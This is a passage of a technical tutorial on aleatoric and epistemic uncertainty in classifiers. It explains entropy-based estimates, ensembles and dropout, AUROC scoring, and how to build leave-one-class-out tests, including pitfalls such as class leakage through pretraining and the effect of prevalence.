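# Leave-one-class-out tests of epistemic uncertainty in classifiers

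## Two kinds of uncertainty in a classifier, and how they are estimated

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. Suppose an engineer trains one on nine kinds of animal and then gives it two new photographs. One is a sharp picture of a tenth kind, which was not in the training data. The other shows one of the original nine, but is too blurred for anyone to tell which. Both should leave the classifier uncertain. A zoologist could identify the animal in the sharp picture, and training on a few hundred labelled photographs of that species would probably enable the classifier to recognise it too. A thousand more photographs with the same blur would not make the animal in the second picture identifiable.

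The sharp picture illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more or better data could supply. The blurred one illustrates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the label given the input, and which more data of the same kind cannot reduce. Total uncertainty includes both. In a leave-one-class-out test, the experimenter deliberately recreates the case of the tenth animal by withholding a class from training, then checks whether the classifier's epistemic uncertainty rises on examples of that class. How much such a test proves depends on how well an unseen class represents everything else the classifier does not know.

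*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the standard introduction to the subject, illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may consider both answers equally likely in each case. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but nothing can tell them how the coin will land before it is tossed.

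The source of a system's uncertainty matters when the system can do something other than guess, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter if the system has to output a label immediately. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair of images much like the two above. If the object is unfamiliar but clearly visible, the system should pass the image to a person or a better model. If something hides the object, a person would do no better with the same image, so the system should take a new picture. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) applies similar reasoning to data collection, recommending more training examples of the same sort when epistemic uncertainty is high and richer measurements of each example when aleatoric uncertainty is high.

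Adding input features can change how much uncertainty there is of each kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when the learner has one feature but separate cleanly when it has a second. The second feature removes uncertainty that looked irreducible, but it increases epistemic uncertainty because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The two terms therefore have a definite meaning only relative to a fixed set of inputs, labels and candidate models. A held-out class does not fit this condition well, because it changes the set of labels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention that this might happen, using the example of a coin toss that suddenly comes out "invalid", and warn that assessing uncertainty then becomes difficult, if not impossible.

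They further divide epistemic uncertainty within a fixed setting into model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the chosen family of models contains a good enough predictor. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about whether training has found the best member of that family. Neural networks are so flexible that researchers usually treat model uncertainty as negligible, and the estimators described below target approximation uncertainty.

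### Getting several predictions for one input

A standard neural network ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores (its logits) into probabilities that sum to one. Those probabilities describe how the label might vary, but not how far to trust the probabilities themselves, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman count a single network as capturing aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. Averaging the predictions of many possible models does not reveal epistemic uncertainty either if one keeps only the average. For example, the predicted probability of heads is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of completely unknown bias. To distinguish the two cases, one has to keep the individual predictions and look at their spread.

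A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data. Only the random seed varies, which controls the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Five to ten networks are usually enough, according to de Jong and colleagues. The networks should produce similar outputs where the training data determine the answer, but their outputs can differ elsewhere. Practitioners interpret this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

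Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and passes the same photograph through the network many times (50 in the experiments of de Jong and colleagues). Each pass switches off different units and yields its own prediction. The same experiments include MC-DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units, and Flipout, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight and draws values from that distribution. All of these methods approximate a Bayesian calculation that averages over every setting of the weights, counting each setting in proportion to its plausibility given the data, because nobody can carry out that calculation exactly for a large network.

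### The entropy decomposition

The usual way to turn several predictions into two numbers goes through entropy. For a probability vector p over K classes,

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes have equal shares. Suppose M members output the vectors p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ for one photograph, with average p̄. Then:

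- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction;
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of H(p⁽¹⁾), …, H(p⁽ᴹ⁾);
- epistemic uncertainty = total minus aleatoric.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit this method to Depeweg and colleagues (2018). The reasoning is that fixing the weights removes all doubt about them, so any remaining entropy must be aleatoric. The difference equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label. It is never negative, because the entropy of an average of probability vectors is at least the average of their entropies. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, write the same quantity as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each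 member's prediction and the mean prediction, which makes it clear that the quantity measures the spread of the predictions.

Three cases with two classes and two members illustrate the uncertainty estimates. The estimates use natural logarithms; with base 2, as in Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 0.693 becomes 1.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic (mutual information) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
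| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first row, both members split the probability evenly. Each prediction has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and so does their average, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero, which is the result we want for the blurred photograph. In the second row, each member assigns a probability of 0.99 to a different class, so each prediction has an entropy of only 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.056. Their average is still an even split, so the averaged prediction alone can't distinguish the two rows, but the epistemic uncertainty is now 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637.

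The third row is the expected result for a sharp photograph of a familiar animal. The tenth animal gives the same result if both members take it for the same known species. The formula uses only the members' outputs, not the training set, so it assigns epistemic uncertainty to an unfamiliar input only if the members disagree about it.

How does the estimate behave as data accumulate? Jain and Bates derive an answer for large training sets, assuming among other things that the model family contains the truth. Mutual information then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, as one would want of a reducible quantity. With two classes it is approximately

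(variance of the predicted probability) / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability of the first class. The denominator makes the same wobble count for more when the true label is nearly certain. A standard deviation of 0.05 in the prediction gives a mutual information of about 0.005 if p is 0.5, and about 0.026 if p is 0.95.

They also ask which part of the epistemic uncertainty a deep ensemble captures, since its members are all trained on the same data. They trained ensembles on the full training set and on many randomly reweighted copies of it, and separated the disagreement due to the random seed from the disagreement due to the choice of data. Most of the disagreement came from the seed, which helps explain why ensembles work as well as they do. But reweighting cannot add a class that is missing from the data. For the tenth animal, both sources of disagreement depend on how differently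 the fitted networks happen to extrapolate.

### Other estimators

The Gaussian logits method is an alternative to the entropy method. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each class's logit, and ensembling or dropout again provides several predictions. The average of the predicted variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means represents epistemic uncertainty. To reduce either one to a single number, the method samples logits with the corresponding variance, passes them through the softmax, averages the resulting probabilities and takes the entropy of that average.

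Evidential networks estimate epistemic uncertainty without repeated predictions. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) describes them as directly learning a representation of their uncertainty over class probabilities. Typically, a single pass produces the parameters of a distribution over probability vectors, and the width of that distribution is the epistemic estimate. In the benchmark for the software library *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), two evidential models were among the worst at distinguishing photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, from photographs of a quite different origin.

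Density and distance scores ignore the predicted labels and measure how close an input lies to the training data, in the input space or in the network's internal representation of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe low density as a stand-in for high epistemic uncertainty, because little constrains a flexible model where there are no training examples. Estimating a density is hard and takes a lot of data, and someone still has to choose the threshold below which it counts as too low.

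Researchers call the two estimates disentangled if each responds only to its own source of uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared several methods and found that the two estimates interact, though ensembles separated them best. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reported that the estimates correlate too highly to be called disentangled. De Jong and colleagues object that even perfectly disentangled estimates would correlate if the images that are hard to learn also tend to be the ambiguous ones, so a high correlation does not show that disentanglement has failed.

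### Why researchers need a proxy

Comparing each estimate with the input's true epistemic uncertainty would settle such arguments directly, but ordinary datasets do not allow it. They give each photograph one label, which is a single draw from an unknown distribution. A picture labelled "cat" might be one that everybody would call a cat, or one that six people in ten would. Without the true probabilities, nobody can compute regret, the part of the classifier's expected error that better knowledge would remove. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the literature uses substitute tasks. In active learning, the uncertainty score determines which examples people should label next. In selective prediction, it determines the inputs on which the classifier should abstain.

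Some datasets carry many labels per image. CIFAR-10H, for example, supplies repeated human labels for images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The spread of the votes, called the annotator distribution, can then serve as a reference for the true label probabilities. Such data are scarce. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested on only two datasets because they needed a ground truth for aleatoric uncertainty. Many projects also discard the individual votes before training and keep only the majority label. Wang and Chau point out that a majority vote can give the same label to an image on which annotators were unanimous and one on which they were badly split. Even when the votes are kept, they can reflect more than aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues note that annotators may disagree because the emotion in a face is truly mixed or because its telltale features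 are hard to spot, and only the first is aleatoric.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the most common substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty. The experimenter mixes ordinary test inputs with inputs from a different distribution from the training data, and checks whether the epistemic score is higher for the OOD inputs. The intuition is that an input from a distribution the predictor has never seen is, as Hofman, Damke and colleagues put it, the "prototypical case of ignorance".

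The foreign inputs may come from another dataset, from artificially corrupted images, or from a class left out of training. De Jong and colleagues prefer to use a left-out class for testing epistemic uncertainty. A corrupted image may be more ambiguous as well as less familiar. A network can learn from its training data that blurred images have unreliable labels, and a rise in aleatoric uncertainty would then be correct. A sharp photograph of an animal from an unseen class avoids this problem. In the closely related task of open-set recognition, the classifier must both reject inputs from unknown classes and assign the remaining inputs to the right known class.

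Researchers usually score OOD detection by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector flags every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so it correctly flags some share of the unseen-class inputs and wrongly flags some share of the known-class inputs. Lowering the threshold raises both shares, and the curve plots one against the other over all thresholds. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen unseen-class input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen known-class input. If two unseen-class photographs score 0.6 and 0.3 and two known-class photographs score 0.4 and 0.1, the unseen-class photograph scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to be lower on the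 unseen class.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It can be 1 even when every photograph of the tenth animal has a mutual information of only 0.02, as long as every photograph of the other nine has less. AUROC can be computed for any score, so an experimenter can also compute it for the aleatoric estimate and see whether the epistemic one does better.

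## How a leave-one-class-out test is built

The version of the test that de Jong and colleagues ran covers two sets of small images, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings, and it is simple enough to serve as a model. For a dataset with ten classes, the steps are:

1. Remove every example of one class, say cats, from the training data. Leave the cats in the test set.
2. Train the classifier from scratch on the other nine classes. If it is a deep ensemble, retrain every member.
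3. Run the classifier on the whole test set, cats included, and record an uncertainty score for each image.
4. Compute the AUROC, with the cats as the unseen-class inputs and the other nine classes as the known-class inputs.
5. Put the cats back, remove the next class, and repeat until every class has had its turn.
6. Report the mean of the ten AUROCs and their spread.

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so each AUROC in step 4 summarises 1,000 × 9,000 = 9 million pairs of images. Computing ten separate AUROCs is safer than pooling all the scores, because each round produces a new classifier with its own scale of uncertainty. A mutual information of 0.1 might be high for the ensemble trained without cats and ordinary for the one trained without ships.

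Step 2 takes nearly all the computation. Ten held-out classes and ten ensemble members require 100 networks per repetition, or 500 for five repetitions with new random seeds. Monte Carlo dropout needs only ten networks per repetition. De Jong and colleagues needed 54 retrainings to compute their paper's main score, which comes from experiments with label noise and smaller training sets. With ten-member ensembles, that meant training 540 networks, which they considered infeasible for models that take a day or more to train. They therefore used three-member ensembles and fewer noise levels and training-set sizes on ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Holding out each ImageNet-1k class in turn would still require 3,000 networks with three-member ensembles.

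### Reporting the spread

A mean AUROC of 0.70 could come from ten classes that all score 0.70, or from five that score 0.95 and five that score 0.45. In the second case, the uncertainty score is worse than chance for half the classes. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Testing the Test*. They held out each class in turn, discarded the labels of the remaining nine, and trained no classifier. Instead, they scored each test image by its distance from the training images or by the density around it. On the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, 43% of the AUROCs were below 0.5, averaged over three scoring methods, compared with 3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

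Reversing the score would improve results for classes below 0.5 but worsen them for classes above it, and nobody knows in advance which kind will appear. Ascárate and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the variance and interquartile range across held-out classes, the share of classes within a small distance of 0.5 (they use 0.05), and the share below 0.5. Their advice also applies to ensembles of classifiers, though their percentages may not. It also helps to report variation between random seeds separately, since results can be repeatable for each class yet differ greatly between classes.

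They also propose a check that requires no training, which measures the fraction of each labelled image's nearest neighbours that belong to other classes. If ten equally large classes were completely mixed together, the average would be about 0.9. On raw pixels, it was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.76 for CIFAR-10, so a held-out class in CIFAR-10 often lies among the known ones. The result depends on how the images are represented, so classes that overlap in raw pixels may still be cleanly separated inside a trained network.

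### Choosing what to hold out

With ten classes, there are ten ways to hold out one, 45 ways to hold out two and 210 ways to hold out four. Training a ten-member ensemble for every set of four would mean training 2,100 networks, so anyone holding out several classes at once will probably have to sample the combinations.

Dhifli and Diallo (2016), in *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, gave an early formal description of the procedure, which they called Leave-P-Class-Out cross-validation, where P is the number of classes held out. The procedure randomly picks a combination of P classes that it has not used before and runs N-fold cross-validation on the remaining classes. It splits their examples into N parts, trains on all but one, and tests on that part plus every example of the held-out classes, repeating until it has tested on each part once. It then picks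 another combination, until it has used them all or reached a preset maximum. Dhifli and Diallo used five folds and at most ten combinations, which makes at most 50 training runs for each value of P. With ten classes and P = 1, ten combinations cover every class, so the procedure becomes a full leave-one-class-out test.

They plotted their results against "openness", the share of all labels that are missing from training. On a set of 1,797 handwritten digits, they raised openness from 0 to 0.8 by holding out up to eight of the ten digits. Because they were studying open-set recognition, they scored the labels (including "unknown") and not the ranking. They used the F-measure instead of plain accuracy because unseen inputs can greatly outnumber known ones, and a classifier that rejects almost everything then looks accurate. The F-measure combines precision (the share of inputs given a label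 for which it is correct) with recall (the share of inputs with that true label that are given it).

Raising P changes the classifier as well as the test. A network trained on two digits has far fewer distinctions to learn than one trained on nine, and the features it learns may be useless for telling the other eight apart. If performance declines as openness rises, training on fewer classes may therefore be part of the reason.

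A single fixed split takes much less compute than a rotation, but the result then depends on the class chosen. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) retrained a classifier of business documents four times, leaving out a different class each time. The same detector reached an AUROC of 0.911 on memos but only 0.818 on scientific documents. A fixed split still makes sense when one class is of particular interest, as a rare disease might be in a medical study.

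The experimenter can also choose the held-out classes at random or pick ones that resemble the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the unseen class. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and a distance score computed from these features had an AUROC of only 0.537. Holding out each CIFAR-10 class in turn includes difficult cases like this, because cats stay in the training set when dogs are held out, but it averages them with easier ones.

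De Jong and colleagues score the test by computing the AUROC for both the epistemic and the aleatoric estimate. They argue that the network cannot have learned how ambiguous the labels of a missing class are, so the aleatoric estimate should be arbitrary for that class and its AUROC close to 0.5. If both estimates separate the held-out class equally well, the test shows that the class makes the classifier uncertain, but not that the epistemic estimate specifically identifies a lack of knowledge.

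Some known images are hard, and the classifier gets some wrong, so high uncertainty on those is reasonable even though it lowers the AUROC. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) therefore also reports separate AUROCs against correctly classified and misclassified known images. If the AUROC is much lower against the misclassified images, the score cannot easily distinguish images of an unseen class from difficult images of known classes.

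### How a held-out class gets back in

The simplest mistake is to call a class unseen when the classifier has trained on it. Balachandran noticed this mistake after getting an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents. The split treated memos as the unseen class, but memos were in the classifier's training data and among the examples that defined "normal" for the detector, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to the 0.911 mentioned above. With the original model and advertisements as the unseen class, which were absent from training, the AUROC was 0.936.

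Balachandran turned this into a test for leaks that doesn't require retraining the network. A simple linear classifier is trained with the true labels to separate the supposedly unseen class from the others, using the network's internal features. If it succeeds almost perfectly while every detector that doesn't use labels does badly (an AUROC below 0.65), the network has probably learned to recognise that class in training. In experiments with known answers, the test detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean splits. These results come from one independent researcher, and all 52 cases use four networks trained on two related sets of images, so the error rates may well differ elsewhere.

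Tuning the settings on the held-out class is a subtler leak. Dhifli and Diallo's classifier draws a sphere around each known class and rejects inputs that fall outside all of them, and one parameter controls the size of the spheres. They tested one version with a fixed value and another with whichever value in a range worked best at each level of openness. In real use nobody knows how many classes are missing, so the tuned version uses information that a deployed classifier would not have. The two versions performed almost equally on the digits, but the tuned version did better on a set of face photographs when 10% of the people were unseen.

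AUROC needs no threshold, but an experimenter can still tune the dropout rate, the length of training or the uncertainty score on the held-out class. Holding out a second class for tuning avoids this. For example, an ensemble trained without cats and dogs can be used to choose a score on dogs and test it on cats, or the reverse. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so with ten networks per ensemble, this takes 450 networks instead of the 100 needed to hold out one class at a time.

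Near-duplicate classes cause problems even when the code is correct. ImageNet-1k has separate classes for laptop and notebook computers, so we learn little by removing only one. *COSTARR* (2025), a paper on open-set recognition, reports that a commonly used set of "unknown" classes from ImageNet-21K overlaps with ImageNet-1k by more than 40%. A classifier that is confident about such images may be right, but its confidence still lowers its AUROC. *In or Out?* (2023) addressed the same problem in individual images. According to Balachandran's summary of that work, known classes accounted for more than half the images in some widely used OOD test sets. The benchmark *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) therefore uses cleaned versions of older test sets for comparison.

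Removing a class's label does not always remove its objects from the training images. Li and colleagues point out that many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, though each has only one label. If an experimenter deletes every image labelled "bicycle", bicycles will still appear in the background of street scenes, and the network may learn to associate them with another class or to ignore them. The same problem occurs on a larger scale if the experimenter trains the network on all the images without labels before removing the class.

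### Pretrained networks

Engineers build many classifiers by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large general collection and training it further on their own data. If the large collection included cats, removing cats from the fine-tuning data does not make them unseen.

Li and colleagues compared 54 models on ImageNet-1k, using other classes from ImageNet-21K as the unseen inputs. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which had probably trained on these classes, had a much higher AUROC than models with almost the same accuracy on the known classes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to this overlap, which is plausible, but ImageNet-21K is also larger and more varied than ImageNet-1k, and variety alone could produce better features. *In or Out?* also found that models pretrained only on ImageNet-21K were the best detectors, and the same two explanations are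 possible. Telling them apart would require pretraining again without the test classes.

Exposure during pretraining can also make a class harder to detect. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) deliberately took its unseen inputs from the pretraining data. Networks pretrained with labels detected them well. Some networks pretrained without labels did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5, when CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) supplied the known classes. According to the paper, labelled pretraining gathers these images into compact groups away from the known classes, whereas unlabelled pretraining scatters them, and some fall inside regions the classifier assigns to known classes. Pretraining can therefore make the test either too easy or too hard, so one can't simply subtract a correction for it.

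A pretrained model may have seen the held-out class even if its pretraining data contains no copies of the test images. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) searched the 14.2 million images of ImageNet-21K for copies of the 60,000 in CIFAR-10 and found none, but ImageNet-21K has many other images of cats, ships and trucks. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) concedes that it is questionable to test a pretrained model on anomalies that its pretraining data may have included. In partial defence of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, it cites the finding of CLIP's developers that removing overlapping data hardly lowered the model's average performance. That finding bears on whether CLIP had memorised test images, but it does not show how CLIP would treat a kind of object it had never seen.

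A better audit compares the classes themselves. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) looked for words shared by the class names of ImageNet-1k and a test collection, then used CLIP to measure how similar the names are in meaning. It found considerable overlap, even in satellite images and pictures of human actions. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing on specialised material such as pathology slides, which is less likely to resemble CLIP's training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* takes the simplest precaution and trains all 56 of its networks on ImageNet-1k alone.

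An ensemble's uncertainty also depends on how its members were initialized. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights and found much lower epistemic uncertainty than in ensembles trained from scratch. Members that start from the same weights tend to disagree less, whichever class is held out, so a test on such an ensemble may reflect the shared starting point as much as the missing class.

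It is still reasonable to test a pretrained classifier. If a deployed system will use CLIP, its developers will want to know how CLIP behaves. But the unseen class should then be one that the pretraining data probably lacked. Otherwise, the test measures how the classifier recognises familiar things that are missing from the list of classes.

### Left-out classes used in training

Some methods leave out classes to train a better detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018) randomly divided the CIFAR-10 classes into five groups of two and trained five networks. Each network learned to classify the eight classes in four of the groups, and also trained on the fifth group's images without their labels. An extra loss term penalised the network unless the average entropy of its predictions was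 higher on the fifth group than on the other four by at least a set margin (0.4 in their experiments).

At test time, every image goes through all five networks. A picture of a cat belongs to the left-out group of only one network, so the other four should be confident about it. All five should be uncertain about a picture of something that none of them was trained on. Vyas and colleagues average the entropies and the highest class probabilities over the five networks to get a single score.

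This method only superficially resembles a leave-one-class-out test. Each network is trained to be uncertain about its left-out classes, and the ensemble as a whole is trained to recognize all ten. High uncertainty on a left-out group therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the network would be uncertain about classes absent from its training. Vyas and colleagues evaluated the method on other material, including random noise and photographs of scenes. They also set aside one foreign dataset, iSUN, for choosing settings and deciding which version of each network to keep. That is good practice, although iSUN consists of scene photographs, as does one of the final test datasets.

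How well such training works on other classes depends on their similarity to the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A leave-one-class-out test of a method like this would require removing a class from the training data of all five networks, so that it appeared neither as a known class nor as an example of "anything else".

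### Prevalence

Suppose an ensemble trained on nine classes of CIFAR-10 has a threshold that flags 50% of the held-out images and 20% of the known ones. The test set contains 1,000 held-out and 9,000 known images, so the threshold raises 500 true alarms and 1,800 false ones, and 22% of the alarms are correct. In use, images from unseen classes might be much rarer. If they make up 1% of 10,000 images, the same rates give 50 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, and about 2.5% of the alarms are correct.

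| Test set of 10,000 images | Unseen | Known | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four classes held out | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 63% |
| One class held out | 1,000 | 9,000 | 500 | 1,800 | 22% |
| 1% of inputs unseen | 100 | 9,900 | 50 | 1,980 | 2.5% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it does not depend on how many inputs of each kind there are. This makes it convenient for comparing uncertainty estimates, but almost all alarms can be false even when the AUROC is respectable.

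Measures that depend on how common unseen inputs are need more care. Dhifli and Diallo's procedure splits the examples of known classes across five test sets but puts every held-out example in all five. With half of the ten digits held out and about 180 examples of each digit, every test set has about 900 unseen examples and 180 known ones. Unseen inputs make up 83% of the test, though the openness is only 0.5. An F-measure from such a test would not predict the F-measure in an application where unseen inputs are rare.

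### Tests with similar names

In one-versus-rest anomaly detection, one class is normal and all the others are anomalies. A detector might train only on the cats in CIFAR-10 and then have to flag images from the other nine classes. Liznerski and colleagues describe this as the standard benchmark for anomaly detection in images. A leave-one-class-out test reverses the proportions by training on every class but one. One-versus-rest detection also involves no classification among normal classes, because there is only one.

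Liznerski and colleagues also use the name "leave-one-class-out", but for a harder benchmark that merges all but one of the classes into a single normal class. The split is the same as in the test described here, and Ascárate and colleagues also use this split, but the detector gets no labels for the known classes. It therefore cannot produce competing predictions about an image's class, and mutual information between label and weights has no meaning. Liznerski and colleagues note that methods with access to the labels usually detect foreign inputs better, so AUROCs from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

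Another common design leaves out a source of data. A developer might train on scans from four hospitals and test on scans from a fifth, with the same list of diagnoses throughout. Li and colleagues call this a covariate shift, which preserves the labels, and distinguish it from the semantic shift that a new class brings. The classifier can still label the fifth hospital's scans correctly, so its confidence may be justified, and the developer can check whether its uncertainty rises where its errors do. When a class is held out instead, every label the classifier gives to examples of that class is wrong, so confidence in those labels is never justified.

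## Theory: why an unseen class should raise epistemic uncertainty, and why it may not

When a class is missing from training, the training data put no direct constraint on what the classifier outputs for it. Training a network to label nine kinds of animal correctly rules out nearly every setting of its weights, but many settings remain, and these can give different outputs for a tenth kind. The members of an ensemble that contains several of these settings should therefore disagree about the tenth kind, so the ensemble's mutual information should be high. Retraining the ensemble with labelled photographs of that kind should make its members agree on those too, and the mutual information should fall.

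*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that is high for an input unlike those in the training set and falls once that input is added to the set. The paper also gives a one-dimensional example in which the argument holds. In a region without training data, five networks ranged from confident to undecided. The ensemble's mutual information was high only in that region, whereas the entropy of the average prediction was also high where the known classes overlapped.

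In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) describe the same pattern as the aim of Bayesian methods, which try to build an ensemble whose members agree near the training data and disagree more further away. They add that this is hard to guarantee for a network with tens of millions of weights. For the ensemble to disagree on an unseen class, the weight settings that fit the training data must differ in their outputs for that class, and the ensemble must include settings that differ.

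### An example with three classifiers

Suppose two known classes differ in one feature, x₁, which is negative for one class and positive for the other. A second feature, x₂, is 0 in every training example. A logistic classifier gives the positive class the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))).

The training data constrain w₁ but not w₂, which is multiplied by zero in every training example. Three classifiers with weights (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 1) therefore make identical predictions on those examples. The table shows their predictions for an unseen class at four positions.

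| Unseen class at (x₁, x₂) | Probability of the positive class | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | above 0.9999 for all three | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 0.007, 0.5, 0.993 | 0.693 | 0.258 | 0.435 |
| (6, 5) | 0.9991, above 0.9999, above 0.9999 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

At (0, 0) the unseen class looks like an ambiguous example of the known ones, and at (6, 0) it looks like an unusually clear example of the positive class. The classifiers disagree as the argument predicts only at (0, 5). In the last row, x₂ is just as unfamiliar as in the row above and the three classifiers still differ over it, but x₁ pushes all of them so far towards the positive class that the difference hardly affects the probabilities.

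The 0.435 also depends on the initial values of w₂, which the training data don't affect. If the three values of w₂ were −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the classifiers would fit the training data equally well, but their probabilities at (0, 5) would be about 0.38, 0.5 and 0.62, with a mutual information of only 0.020. Ordinary gradient descent changes w₂ by an amount proportional to x₂, which is zero in all the training data, so w₂ keeps its random starting value. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about the unseen class therefore comes from the spread of the initial weights. Weight decay, which is commonly used and shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would pull all three values of w₂ to zero and remove the disagreement without changing any prediction on the known classes.

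### Dependence on the prior

In Bayesian terms, the starting spread acts as a prior, the distribution over models that one assumes before seeing any data. Where there are no data, the prior determines the answer. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) works through the simplest case, estimating the probability of one of two classes from a few observations. It uses a symmetric Beta prior, whose parameter α controls how strongly the prior is concentrated around a probability of one half. With no observations, the estimate is 0.5 for every α, but the variance is 1/(4(2α + 1)), which is 1/12 for α = 1 and 1/84 for α = 10. The reported uncertainty then depends only on the choice of α.

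Failures can come from the prior that a network architecture implies, as well as from crude approximations such as dropout. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible. Such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which a formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are related. A kernel that depends only on the distance between the inputs makes uncertainty rise away from the data, but the kernels that follow from common architectures gave uncertainties that did not reflect where the training data lay. An earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), reports similar behaviour in finite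 networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method.

Better inference alone will not guarantee disagreement on a held-out class. One can design a prior to produce that disagreement, but D'Angelo and Henning note that current methods can impose it only on a specified part of the input space, which may not include the unseen inputs.

Grefsrud and colleagues also tested six algorithms on three synthetic two-class datasets with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated: their stated probabilities roughly matched the observed frequencies. But none of the four deep-learning methods (two kinds of ensemble, an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout) consistently reflected the lack of evidence in regions without data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three datasets, but the result shows that good calibration on known classes doesn't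 ensure a sensible response in regions without data.

### Confidence far from the data

The row for (6, 0) is an example of a general result. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means it divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes its logits with a single linear formula in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data.

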